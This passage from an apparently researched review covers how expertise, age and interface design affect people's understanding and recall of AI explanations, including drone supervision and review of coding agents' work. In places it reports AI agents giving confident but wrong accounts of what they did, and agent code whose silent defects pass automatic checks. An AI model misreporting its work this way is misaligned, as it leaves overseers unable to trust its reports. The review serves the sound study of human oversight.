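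All three robots ran on the same numbers, so displaying them for one robot was no reason to think it more intelligent. The students were partly right, since the numbers did determine the robot's moves and a labelled version might help an engineer. Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict a robot's next move, so the rankings are clearer evidence of misplaced confidence than of misunderstanding. The two groups were similar in age and education, but one came from a university course and the other from an online panel.

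A broader measure is AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of AI that isn't tied to one system. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated how well it explained itself and how well they understood it. People who gave higher ratings for explanation also tended to give higher ratings for understanding, with a standardised coefficient of 0.349, where 0 would mean no link. The coefficient rose by 0.192 for each standard deviation increase in AI literacy, so it was about 0.54 for people one standard deviation above the average and 0.16 for people one below.

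People with some background plausibly get more out of an explanation, but the survey's numbers are all self-ratings, and Rehman notes that people may overestimate their understanding. AI knowledge has made less difference in studies that checked people's answers. Frequent AI users were no better than others at telling which sentences in reasoning text mattered, and in an experiment on radiology reports, described below, self-rated AI knowledge did not predict accuracy.

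### Which format suits whom

Expertise also affects which format works. In the cancer-risk study by Rago and colleagues, the public found text clearer than a chart of the same numbers, but medical students did not. *Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) compared visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions among experts and lay users, and found strong differences between the groups. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but performed significantly worse with them.

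The researchers then combined pictures and text in a hybrid explanation. It led to better understanding than the visual version, especially among lay users, and was no harder to use. The hybrid adds information as well as a second format, so the text may have helped mainly by explaining how to read the picture.

Expertise may be only one of several reasons why the same explanation format helps one overseer and not another. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (Farmer and Ho, 2025) found that the effect of the format in a geography-guessing task depended on people's experience and on their openness, a personality trait.

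### When the explanation is wrong

Experts should be harder to fool, since they can compare an explanation with what they know. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Imperfections of XAI* with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. A quiz divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84 per cent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 per cent.

Each person identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. Half of the people read a short description of the bird's features, and the other half saw the three photographs the system rated most similar. The AI was wrong on six of the 12 birds. Its explanation was also wrong half the time, whether or not its answer was right. A wrong description contained a factual error, such as giving a cerulean warbler a grey head. Wrong photographs mostly showed species other than the one the AI had named.

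| Group and type of explanation | Correct alone | Correct with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, text | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8% | 43% |
| Experts, text | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photographs | 46% | 55% |

The AI alone scored 50 per cent. Non-experts improved a great deal by following its advice but could not outperform it. Experts did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone, so their knowledge helped even when half of the advice was bad.

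Wrong explanations also lowered non-experts' accuracy more when they were photographs than when they were text. Accuracy was 49 per cent with correct explanations of either kind, but fell to 37 per cent with wrong photographs and 43 per cent with wrong text. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that photographs make the task harder for non-experts, who have to identify the birds in the examples as well as the one in the question.

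The most troubling result is that experts were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the photographs explaining the AI's wrong answer all matched it. When experts had answered correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own 57 per cent of the time if the photographs were mixed and did not fit the AI's answer, but only 29 per cent of the time if all three showed the species the AI had wrongly named. Text explanations had no such effect.

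Part of this gap may exist because some of the mismatched photographs showed the bird's true species, so they were direct evidence for the expert's first answer. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler but supported this with three pictures of Tennessee warblers, a contradiction an expert could see at once. The experiment can't show whether non-experts were as easily persuaded to give up a correct answer, because they rarely had one. Only 46 of the 636 first answers from the 53 non-experts were correct.

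The conditions were also unusual. The AI was wrong half the time, and a system that unreliable would not stay in use for long. Participants never found out whether they had been right, so they could not learn the system's weaknesses.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), the chest X-ray experiment, found that text explanations made healthcare practitioners rely too much on the AI. Most of the drone specialists also accepted a false detection. Experts seem better at resisting explanations that contradict themselves or the facts than explanations that neatly fit a wrong answer.

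Spitzer and colleagues learned from the makers of one tool that, at some wildlife organisations, junior biologists match animals with the AI's help and then ask a senior colleague to review the result. If the senior colleague sees the same reassuring photographs, the review may add less than it seems to. Asking the senior colleague to identify the animal before seeing the AI's answer would at least record an independent opinion, although the birdwatchers did that too and many still changed their minds.

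### Readers without training

People without expertise can sometimes catch a bad explanation, provided it uses words they know. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, asked 4,302 people from an online panel whether sentences from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. One group had no AI help, another saw the AI's answer, and a third saw the answer and the words it was based on, such as "normal" and "clear". The researchers collected the data in 2019, using a simple text classifier as the AI. They had three people in each group judge each sentence and scored the majority's answer.

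Explanations raised the odds of a right answer by about half, mostly on the sentences that people without AI help had got wrong. The table shows how often the majority was right on those sentences.

| AI's answer | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

The second row is surprising. When the AI was wrong, its explanation often pointed to words unrelated to a diagnosis, such as "left" or "canal", and readers could tell that these were poor reasons for calling something abnormal. But the row is probably based on only a few dozen answers, because people seldom got a sentence wrong without help and the AI was right about four times in five.

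Task knowledge also helped here. When the three readers rated their health literacy one point higher on a five-point scale, the odds that the majority answered correctly were about 1.9 times as high. Their knowledge of AI made no detectable difference. Both measures were rough self-ratings, but they suggest that knowing the subject matters more than knowing about AI when the explanation consists of ordinary words from the case.

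Explanations also helped more on sentences where people felt unsure of their answers. According to the paper's abstract, explanations worked better when the AI's confidence was high, but the table of results shows a clear benefit only when it was low.

Explanations are harder for readers who don't know the words. Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. The explanations were about science and did not come from AI systems, but AI explanations often contain the same kind of jargon.

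One topic was why some candy gives off sparks of light when crushed. The complete explanation was that crushing the sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy absorbs and releases as light. The circular explanation was only that light can result because candy is crushed. The researchers also wrote an intermediate version, called minimal. They then either added jargon, such as "charged leptons collide", or replaced some of the plain words with it. The table shows how much the average rating changed.

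| Explanation | Jargon | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | No clear change |
| Circular | Replaced plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | Added | No clear change | −0.60 |
| Minimal | Replaced plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Added | No clear change | −0.55 |
| Complete | Replaced plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it nearly always made explanations harder to follow. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. This fits with their findings that people reported fewer gaps when jargon was present, and that invented words such as "dryholysis" worked too. Making the writer sound like an expert doesn't seem to explain the effect, because jargon did that for complete explanations as well without making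 them more satisfying.

Jargon only partly fooled people. Circular explanations averaged 2.81 without jargon and about 3.5 with it, still below the 4.40 average for complete explanations in plain words in a separate experiment. The effect matters to overseers because systems can easily produce circular explanations. For example, "The payment was flagged because its anomaly score exceeded the threshold" means only that the payment looked unusual because the system scored it as unusual.

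A follow-up question that only a complete explanation could answer reduced the effect. So did asking people to write their own explanation, which lowered their satisfaction with the jargon version by 0.42 points and slightly raised it for the plain one. The participants were all laypeople, so the experiments don't show whether specialists are affected too. The AI students' trust in unlabelled numbers suggests that some training in a field doesn't prevent it.

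### Expertise and recall

No published study appears to have compared how well experts and beginners remember an AI explanation. The birdwatchers and the readers of radiology reports could still see the AI's advice when they made their final decisions. The controllers gave their impressions and wore a headset. Ehsan and colleagues' participants ranked the robots after watching all six videos, so they relied on memory, but nobody tested what they remembered.

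General memory research gives reasons to expect experts to remember explanations better than beginners do. Information that takes up several chunks in a beginner's working memory can take up only one in an expert's. An experienced air traffic controller might remember "turn him left behind the other aircraft" as a single manoeuvre, while a student remembers a flight number, a direction and two turning points. Experts can also connect a new reason to ones they already know, which helps them encode it.

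Expert knowledge could also cause errors. In the chatbot experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, false memories were more common when the problem was familiar. Experts know the usual reasons for a decision, so they may later "remember" one that the system never gave. The most important explanations to remember accurately are often the unusual ones, such as one showing that a wolf classifier relied on snow.

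Experts might also read less of the AI's explanations. One study tentatively suggested that people pay attention to explanations mainly when the AI disagrees with them. If so, experts who often agree with a good system would remember little about how it reaches its answers.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving experts and beginners the same explanations, half with the expected reason and half with an odd one, and asking for the reasons a day later. If knowledge mainly helps memory, experts should recall both halves better than beginners. If experts also use it to fill gaps in memory, they should do best on the expected reasons but replace some of the odd ones with plausible reasons of their own. Counting those replacements would matter as much as counting correct answers, because an investigator has little cause to doubt an expert's plausible reason.

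## How age changes what overseers remember

Most research on older people and AI explanations is about what kind of explanation they would like. In one study, a researcher interviewed 28 people about what AI should explain, and in two others, older people rated the explanations of an imaginary household assistant. None of the three tested what participants remembered, and no study seems to have compared how well younger and older people recall AI explanations. Predictions about older overseers therefore have to come from general memory research, in which people studied weather forecasts, word lists and health advice.

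Most of that research leaves out the ages at which people usually work as overseers, because the younger participants are typically in their twenties and the older ones around 70. The experiments below therefore don't show how much of the difference appears by, for example, age 55.

### Exact details and general meaning

Older people tend to lose verbatim memory more than gist memory. Gallo, Hargis and Castel (2019), in *Memory for Weather Information in Younger and Older Adults*, tested this with 47 students, aged 20 on average, and 40 people from the surrounding community, aged 68 on average. Each person studied a seven-day forecast for two minutes, then wrote down every detail they remembered about each day, such as the temperatures and the chance of rain. They also answered two questions about the gist, namely which days would suit a picnic and which called for an umbrella. Everyone then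 repeated the task with another forecast.

The students recalled 43 per cent of the details and the older group 29 per cent. The two groups did about equally well on the picnic and umbrella questions, but those were worth only five points per forecast, so a small age difference could have gone unnoticed. However, Gallo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with grocery prices that showed the same pattern. Older people were as likely as younger ones to remember that the milk was overpriced, but less likely to remember that it cost $15.99.

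If this also holds for AI explanations, older and younger overseers should be equally good at remembering that missing rental history counted most against an applicant, but older overseers should be less able to recall that its score was +0.40.

To draw attention to the gist, the researchers told half of the participants beforehand that they would have to name the best days for a picnic and an umbrella. These participants recalled 33 per cent of the exact details, against 42 per cent for the others, and their gist memory was not reliably better. Employers who tell overseers to concentrate on the main point might therefore make them remember less detail without improving their memory of the gist. The paper also reports that people without the extra instruction improved on the gist questions with practice, but it gives their averages as 52.9 and 52.8 per cent, so at least one figure is probably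 a mistake.

Designers can also put the gist into the explanation. For example, they can write "The infection is very unlikely to be bacterial" instead of the verbatim figure, "There is a 7 per cent chance that the infection is bacterial." In *The Influence of Verbatim Versus Gist Formatting*, Nolte, Löckenhoff and Reyna examine how the two formats affect how younger and older adults gather information and make decisions. Those outcomes are separate from recall, because a format can help someone decide while it is on the screen even if they remember little of it later.

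The weather results suggest that older overseers would remember more of the second sentence. But that sentence also gives one interpretation of the number, and doctors may disagree about what the number means. If the explanation included both sentences, overseers could still check the number.

### Keeping facts attached to the right thing

Some older participants in the weather experiment remembered a detail but put it on the wrong day, for example by giving Monday's high temperature for Wednesday. Gallo and colleagues did not count these errors, but they cite earlier research in which older people had more trouble remembering which things belong together and where information came from.

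An experiment with pairs of similar products, such as two brands of jam, suggests that gist memory holds up with age only when nothing interrupts the comparison. Younger and older people were about equally good at remembering which brand was the better buy if they saw the two one after the other. When they saw other groceries in between, younger people did better.

An overseer's messages rarely arrive in such a tidy order. A message about one drone's height may come between two about another drone's battery, which can cause mix-ups at any age. The jam result suggests that this interleaving would hinder older overseers more, and that a display could help by keeping each drone's messages together. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on overseers.

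The older group did as well as the students on the picnic and umbrella questions, even though these also required people to link a day with its weather. The pairing had a practical consequence in those questions, which may have made it easier to store than a day and a temperature.

### Choosing what to remember

Overseers can't remember every explanation, so it matters whether they remember the important ones. To study how people prioritise what they remember, psychologists use value-directed remembering tasks, in which each word on a list is worth a number of points and people try to score as highly as they can by recalling words. Earlier research found that older people recall fewer words than younger people but favour the valuable ones about as strongly.

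In *Strategic value-directed remembering in younger and older adults*, Hoover, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still holds when the valuable words are hard to remember. Each word was worth either 1 to 3 points or 10 to 12. In some experiments, easy words were short, common and concrete, and hard words were longer, rarer and more abstract. In another experiment, easy words stayed on the screen for five seconds and hard words for one second. The students were about 20 years old on average, and the older participants about 72.

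The table shows how strongly each group favoured high-value words, measured as the gap in recall between high-value and low-value words divided by the typical spread of scores. A score of 0 would mean no preference.

| Experiment | People | Younger, valuable words easy | Younger, valuable words hard | Older, valuable words easy | Older, valuable words hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard words, separate groups for each pairing | 217 | 1.74 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 0.44 |
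| Easy and hard words, all pairings in each list | 117 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| Long and short viewing time | 320 | 1.38 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Older people were as selective as students when the valuable words were easy, but their preference for valuable words shrank to between a quarter and a third of its size when those words were hard. The students' preference shrank much less, except in the experiment with viewing times.

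The evidence for an age difference is uneven. The difference was statistically significant in the experiment with separate groups and the one with viewing times, but not in the one with all pairings in each list. Even in the experiment with viewing times, the largest, a model without the age difference fitted the data about as well as one with it in a Bayesian analysis. The students also took part for course credit and the older people for pay, so their motives may have differed.

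One possible reason for the difference is how people studied. In the viewing-time experiment, students reported using more effective methods, such as forming a mental image or linking words in a sentence, for high-value words than for low-value ones. Older people used these methods less, and about equally often for both kinds of words.

In oversight, important explanations are often harder to remember because they are unusual and complicated. "Height sensors disagree, using camera estimate" matters more than "Battery at 60 per cent" but is harder to remember. An older overseer might remember the battery message and forget the other, even while knowing which one matters more. Designers could make important messages easier to remember by wording them briefly and concretely and leaving them on the screen for longer. In the viewing-time experiment, people recalled 33 per cent of the words they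 saw for five seconds and 24 per cent of those they saw for one.

### Whether older people need sound and pictures

Advice on writing for older people often recommends video, or speech with pictures. The reasoning is that people process sights and sounds partly separately, so using both makes more working memory available. Older people usually have less working memory, so they should gain the most.

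Bol, van Weert and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Modality and Narration Style on Recall*, tested recall in 440 members of a Dutch online panel, who learned about a treatment that destroys lung tumours with radio waves. Some read about it and others watched a video of someone describing it. Each format had a formal version and a conversational version told by a patient.

In *Memory for health information*, Stacey, Atkin and colleagues (2024) used advice from British health service websites on subjects such as vitamin D and healthy eating. Each participant read about one subject, listened to a recording about another, and watched actors play a doctor and patient discussing a third. One of the two older groups wore hearing aids, which gave the researchers another reason to expect video to help.

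| | Bol and colleagues | Stacey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Younger group | 236 people, aged 42 on average | 78 people, aged 26 on average |
| Older group | 204 people, aged 69 on average | 78 with normal hearing, aged 68 on average, and 78 with hearing aids, aged 71 on average |
| Memory test | 11 open questions | 10 questions, then free recall |
| Effect of format | Video 34.5%, text 29.8% | No difference between text, speech and video |
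| Extra benefit for older people | None found | None found |
| Difference in recall between age groups | Scores similar | None found |

Bol and colleagues found a real but small advantage for video, about one point out of 22. The conversational video scored highest, at 36.9 per cent, compared with 32.2 for the formal video and 29.1 for the formal text. A doctor behind a desk spoke in the formal video and a patient on a sofa in the conversational one, so the speaker may have mattered as much as the style. Stacey and colleagues' actors used a formal style, which may be one reason their videos did not help. Another may be that the tumour treatment was unfamiliar, while most people have heard something about healthy eating.

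The two experiments had different results for video, but neither gives a reason to choose it specifically for older people. Both tested memory straight after the lesson, and neither involved an AI system. Reading also lets people set their own pace, which a recording usually doesn't. Bol and colleagues cite research in which older people needed more time than younger people to recall the same amount.

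In *The benefits of socioemotional learning strategies and video formats* (2024), people aged 55 and over learned to use an invented medical app from either a ten-minute video or an eight-page manual. On a test about 24 hours later, they scored 67 per cent after the video and 58 per cent after the manual. The study had no younger group for comparison.

Some participants had also learned a study method. Conventional methods, such as repeating the information or forming a mental image, did not raise scores. Thinking about how the app related to their own lives and feelings raised scores from 65 to 70 per cent, but only among people who watched the video. The researchers conclude that the video's advantage over the manual depended on this method. However, the video and the manual were tested in separate experiments, and the manual experiment ran partly during the COVID-19 pandemic, so other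 differences between the groups may have contributed to the advantage. Still, learning what an app's icons do is similar to what an overseer does when a new tool arrives.

### What older people want from an AI explanation

Van Leersum (2026) interviewed 28 people aged 66 to 86 in the Netherlands for *What should AI explain to you?* and found that they disagreed about whether AI should explain itself at all. A few thought technology works best if people leave it alone, and others felt they would never understand an explanation. Among those who wanted one, some hoped to understand it themselves, at least in outline. Others wanted someone more capable, such as a care professional, to understand it and pass it on. Still others wanted to question the AI and make the decision together with it.

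One woman wanted to know, without any mathematics, what information a medical decision rested on and what she should do about it, which is close to a plain-language reason. However, only three of the 28 people had knowingly used AI, so most were imagining explanations they had never seen. An overseer is also in a different position from someone who wants help, because others would ask the overseer for it.

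In another study, people reacted to specific explanations. Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, showed storyboards of a household robot called Rosey to 23 people aged 65 to 78. Twelve had mild cognitive impairment, which means more trouble with memory or thinking than is usual for their age, and the other 11 were their partners. Rosey gave a reminder, for instance to stretch, or an emergency alert, for instance about smoke, and then explained it in four ways. The explanations for the smoke alert drew on

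- an earlier conversation, in which the person had mentioned forgetting to switch off the stove;
- sensors in the home, such as a smoke detector that had just gone off;
- the person's recent activity, which was leaving the kitchen while food was cooking;
- the system's own confidence, which was about 95 per cent.

For routine reminders, people rated explanations based on earlier conversations most positively. In emergencies, they favoured explanations based on the sensors and wanted Rosey to be brief. The confidence score did worst in both situations. One participant said, "If she says she's 92% confident, I want to know based on what."

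Niharika Mathur, who led the study, said that younger people like numbers in explanations and rely on them too much, while older adults are the opposite (Georgia Tech, 2026). The study had no younger group, so it can't support that comparison. The confidence explanation contained only a number and no reason, so a younger person might also have asked what the 95 per cent was based on. Participants with technical careers or more experience of technology were more open to scores, which suggests that background may matter as much as age.

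Some participants liked the idea that the robot, Rosey, would remember things they had forgotten. But when Rosey bases an explanation on an earlier conversation, someone who can't remember that conversation can't tell whether Rosey has reported it correctly. Overseers of any age could have the same problem on long shifts, unless the display links to a record of what they said.

The tone of an explanation can also change how people rate it. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), 140 Americans, aged 66 on average, watched a fictional voice assistant called Robin explain reminders and alerts. Robin cited either earlier conversations or sensors, and each participant heard one of four personalities. The researchers kept the facts the same across personalities, but the wording differed. An agreeable Robin ended an explanation about the rubbish with "I thought a reminder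 now might be helpful", and a disagreeable one with "Take it out now."

People rated the agreeable Robin higher on six of seven measures, including trust and willingness to rely on it, but not on intelligence. Since the facts were identical, the wording alone raised their trust. A friendly tone may suit a reminder about rubbish, but it could make someone supervising a system less vigilant without giving them better evidence.

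Explanations based on sensors also scored higher for trust, reliance and satisfaction, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points on five-point scales. These explanations helped more in emergencies, which matches what people said about Rosey.

The findings on reliance here come from a questionnaire. None of the three studies observed what older people do when an AI system is wrong, so they can't show whether older overseers would be more or less prone to automation bias than younger ones.

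Older people may remember the explanations they prefer better than the ones they don't, but that prediction needs a recall test. "The smoke detector in the kitchen just went off" is concrete, and Hoover and colleagues cite research in which concrete words helped older people's memory more than younger people's. A confidence score is an exact number without context, the kind of detail that the older group in the weather experiment tended to forget.

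### Separating age from experience

An overseer of 60 has often done the job for decades, so age and experience usually come together, as they did among the air traffic controllers. Memory researchers can separate the two by choosing material that nobody knows better than anyone else. Word lists and the temperatures in an invented forecast come close to this, because experience gives little help in remembering them. Older people did worse on both. The age difference disappeared with Stacey and colleagues' health advice, which older participants may have known more about. These participants scored lower than younger ones on tests of speed and working memory but higher on vocabulary. The researchers suggest that knowledge and reading experience made up for lower speed and working memory, although they did not measure participants' prior knowledge of the subjects.

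AI explanations contain both meaningful and arbitrary details. An experienced pilot can make sense of a drone flying lower in mist, but which drone it was is arbitrary. Experience should therefore help an older overseer remember why something happened more than which drone it happened to.

Interest in the subject may also affect memory. Stacey and colleagues cite an experiment in which younger and older people learned answers to trivia questions. For older people, interest in a question predicted memory more strongly after a week than after an hour, while for younger people the link weakened over that time. If this also holds at work, laboratory tests with dull material could underestimate what committed older overseers remember.

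Other research also suggests that laboratory tests underestimate older people's memory. Mittan (2026), in *Older adults recall their memories in richer detail in everyday life*, reports two papers by University of Arizona psychologists in which older adults recalled memories more vividly when questioned in everyday settings. Those memories were of their own lives, which are very different from a system's reason for refusing a loan, but a similar difference might still appear if researchers tested overseers at their own desks.

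Group averages are also a poor guide to what one person will remember. In the weather experiment, the older group's scores for exact details varied more than the students'. If those scores followed a bell curve, roughly one older person in six would have scored higher than the average student. An employer would learn more about what a particular overseer remembers by asking them about the previous day's explanations than by checking their age.

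## How explanation designs are tested in supervisory work

Most experiments on AI explanations ask people to judge one case at a time and give them nothing else to do. An overseer also has to notice which case needs judging while other work goes on. A few studies have come closer to this, using drones, a simulated rover and AI agents that write computer code. Their participants were mostly crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) or programmers in a laboratory. None of these studies tested what participants could recall of an explanation hours or days later.

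### Watching four drones

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang first showed recordings of their drone interface to 26 students from a class on drone software. When several drones changed course at once, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check everything that happened. The researchers then moved the main facts from a larger box into the short message beside each drone's icon, and showed the box only when the software was unsure of its decision.

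They tested the new version on 78 crowd workers with no drone experience and on seven specialists, who included pilots and developers. Everyone took the role of an emergency responder. Each crowd worker watched one of five recorded missions, which lasted about 90 seconds, and each specialist watched all five. The researchers froze the recording after an explanation had appeared, as in SAGAT, and asked people to describe the mission. The crowd workers also answered multiple-choice questions about the weather, the drones' height and speed, and whether the drones had acted sensibly. The table shows the crowd workers' results.

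| What happened in the mission | Mission status perceived correctly | Median workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| One drone tracked a "person" who was not there | 23% | 66.0 |
| One drone correctly detected mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| One drone found a real person and another reported mist that did not exist, with short messages | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| The same two events, with detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
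| One drone had a mechanical failure and another changed its route | 49% | 74.0 |

When two events happened at once, 64 per cent of crowd workers understood both events with short messages, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations. Only a quarter of the people with detailed explanations noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking. The extra figures and pictures apparently took time that people needed for the other drone. However, people rated how demanding the work felt almost the same with both formats.

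The gap between 64 and 48 per cent amounts to roughly three people, because an average of about 16 crowd workers saw each mission. Understanding an event in this study also seems to mean knowing what a drone had reported and done, so someone could count as aware of the mist message without noticing that there was no mist.

Crowd workers did worse when the explanation was false (23 per cent) than when it was true (62.5 per cent), and five of the seven specialists accepted the false detection of a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. The study can't establish this, because it had no group without explanations. The two missions also differed in more than whether the explanation was true, since one involved an object on the ground and the other mist. Ten of the 15 comments about objects being hard to recognise in the video came from the mission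 with the false detection. About four in five crowd workers in that mission looked at the video or mentioned wanting to, so many may have tried to check but been unable to tell.

Checking fell sharply when two events happened at once, with only about 20 per cent of crowd workers looking at the video from both drones. The specialists also favoured one event over the other. In the mission with short messages, all seven confirmed that the person was real, but only two noticed that the mist was not real.

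That mission also shows a weakness in the rule for when to show details. The software was confident about the mist, so the interface left out the box with the video frames. Overseers got the least evidence about a confident mistake, which is the kind they most need help with. The researchers suggest also ranking explanations by how much harm a wrong action could do, but they did not test this.

Participants correctly reported about four details on average, however many events there were, and the researchers recommend limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information. That average is a rough basis for a limit because what people report about a short recording depends on the questions and their effort as well as on working memory.

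The researchers discarded 31 answers for being vague or irrelevant. Some of those may have come from people who did not understand the mission, so the remaining answers probably make the interface look clearer than it was. The participant counts also don't add up, since removing 34 of the 109 people who passed the screening test leaves 75, not 78. Participants could only watch, not take control of a drone, so the study shows what they noticed but not whether they would have stepped in.

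### Explaining each step when it comes up

An overseer can also get too much information if a system explains its whole plan at the start. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested whether spreading the explanation through the task works better.

They treat an explanation as a set of corrections to a person's picture of the robot. For example, someone who doesn't know that a rover has to calibrate its camera before taking a photograph will find the calibration step pointless. An explanation is complete when the robot's plan makes sense in the corrected picture, which the researchers define as

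cost of the robot's plan = cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal

where both costs are worked out using what the person now believes. If the person thinks that calibration is unnecessary, a cheaper plan without it seems available and the equation fails. Telling the person about calibration restores it.

The standard method finds the smallest set of corrections that makes the equation true and gives them all before the robot starts. The new method gives each correction just before an action that the person would not otherwise have expected. The researchers built three versions. The first keeps every action so far consistent with the person's understanding. The second considers only the next action, assuming that busy people don't look back. The third accepts any equally efficient plan that starts the same way, so it has less to explain.

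In the experiment, crowd workers supervised a simulated rover that collected soil and rock samples, took pictures and sent the results to a lander. The researchers had left some facts out of the introduction, such as the rover's limited storage and the need to calibrate the camera. The rover took 30 actions, including two random ones that the researchers had planted. Participants judged whether each action was questionable, and also solved three spatial puzzles to keep them busy. The researchers recruited 150 people, 30 for each type of explanation, and analysed data from 94 of them.

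| When the explanation came | People analysed | Actions questioned (2 were planted) | Actions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 19 | 7.3 | 80.4% |
| Split into parts, spread evenly regardless of the action | 19 | 8.8 | 74.6% |
| Just before the action concerned, three versions | 18 to 20 each | 4.9 to 5.3 | 85.2% to 87.2% |

People who got each explanation when it was needed questioned fewer sound actions and rated the work as less demanding. People who got the same parts at arbitrary moments did worse than people who got everything at the start, so breaking up the explanation was not enough to produce this benefit. A message about calibration is probably most useful right before the calibration, when the reader has a question it can answer.

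The study found fewer false alarms, but it is much less informative about catching errors. The researchers excluded 56 people for failing to identify the planted actions, a failure that a test of oversight should count. For each type of explanation, 18 to 20 of the original 30 people remained, so the timing made no visible difference to how many passed. The paper's averages also imply that those who remained found only about one and a half of the two planted actions, so the filter may have removed only people who missed both.

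The explanation came just before the action, so no one had to remember anything for long. This is a sensible way to reduce how much an overseer has to remember during a task, but it may leave them less able to describe the whole plan afterwards, which the experiment did not test.

### Checking the work of AI agents

AI agents change the overseer's job because much of the checking happens after a long series of steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe three practices in scientific work with agents: auditing results afterwards, monitoring the agent live, and steering it. They argue that agents need more than a human in the loop.

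The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also did a lot before the agent started. They set limits on what it could do, drafted a plan with it, and split the work into pieces small enough to check. When reviewing the finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
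- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons and its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

The shortcut based on the plan works only if the agent followed the plan. One developer said the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10 per cent of the time but still sounded confident. Some developers ran two agents on the same task and felt safer when the agents agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

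Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Interviews can't show how many errors go unnoticed as a result, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a controlled experiment. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, most with intermediate Python skills, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

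One task was to calculate a member's running balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

People missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The table shows how far they got.

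| What people did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Ran general checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the actual fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not see what it meant | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Nearly everyone did some checking beyond what the task required, but in about half the cases they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault. Asking the agent to "check the code" counted as a general check, which looks like oversight in a log but leaves the system under review to judge its own work.

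Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had found the defect. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were more likely to have found the defect when they said they had checked more thoroughly than usual. They also spent longer on the defects they fixed than on those they didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

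Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

A visible fault seemed to sharpen people's attention, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second sequence, so this is a hint at most. People also did better in the second half of the study (51 per cent, against 28 per cent in the first), after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. This fits the idea that overseers need feedback, but practice could also explain it.

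The experiment did not vary the agent's explanations, so it can't show whether a better one would have helped. It does show that a useful explanation would have to say what had not been tested. The message that the code "passed all checks" was true and reassuring, but telling people that no check had involved a refund would have pointed them to the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues propose displays that make clear which requirements remain untested, but they have not tried one. Silent defects appeared in a third of the tasks, and people found them far more often in some tasks (75 per cent) than in others (8 per cent), so the overall miss rate should not be applied to other work.

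### Shared notes instead of memory

Tools can also reduce how much an overseer has to remember. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one for developers whose coding agents keep notes between sessions. In interviews, 12 developers complained that they couldn't see which notes an agent was using. One opened his agent's notes during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. Most of the developers rarely looked at individual entries, and outdated rules kept shaping the agents' work.

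MemoSync turns the notes into a list that the developer and the agent share. Suppose an online shop has a rule that the software must store prices as whole cents. The tool works in four stages:

1. When the agent proposes a new note, the developer approves, edits or rejects it.
2. Before each piece of work, the tool lists the notes that the agent will use and what it will use them for.
3. While the agent works, its replies cite the notes, and the developer can stop it on seeing one misapplied.
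4. Afterwards, a separate check compares the work with each note. If the agent charged 12.5 instead of 1250 for an order of $12.50, the check marks the rule about cents as violated, even if the agent never cited it.

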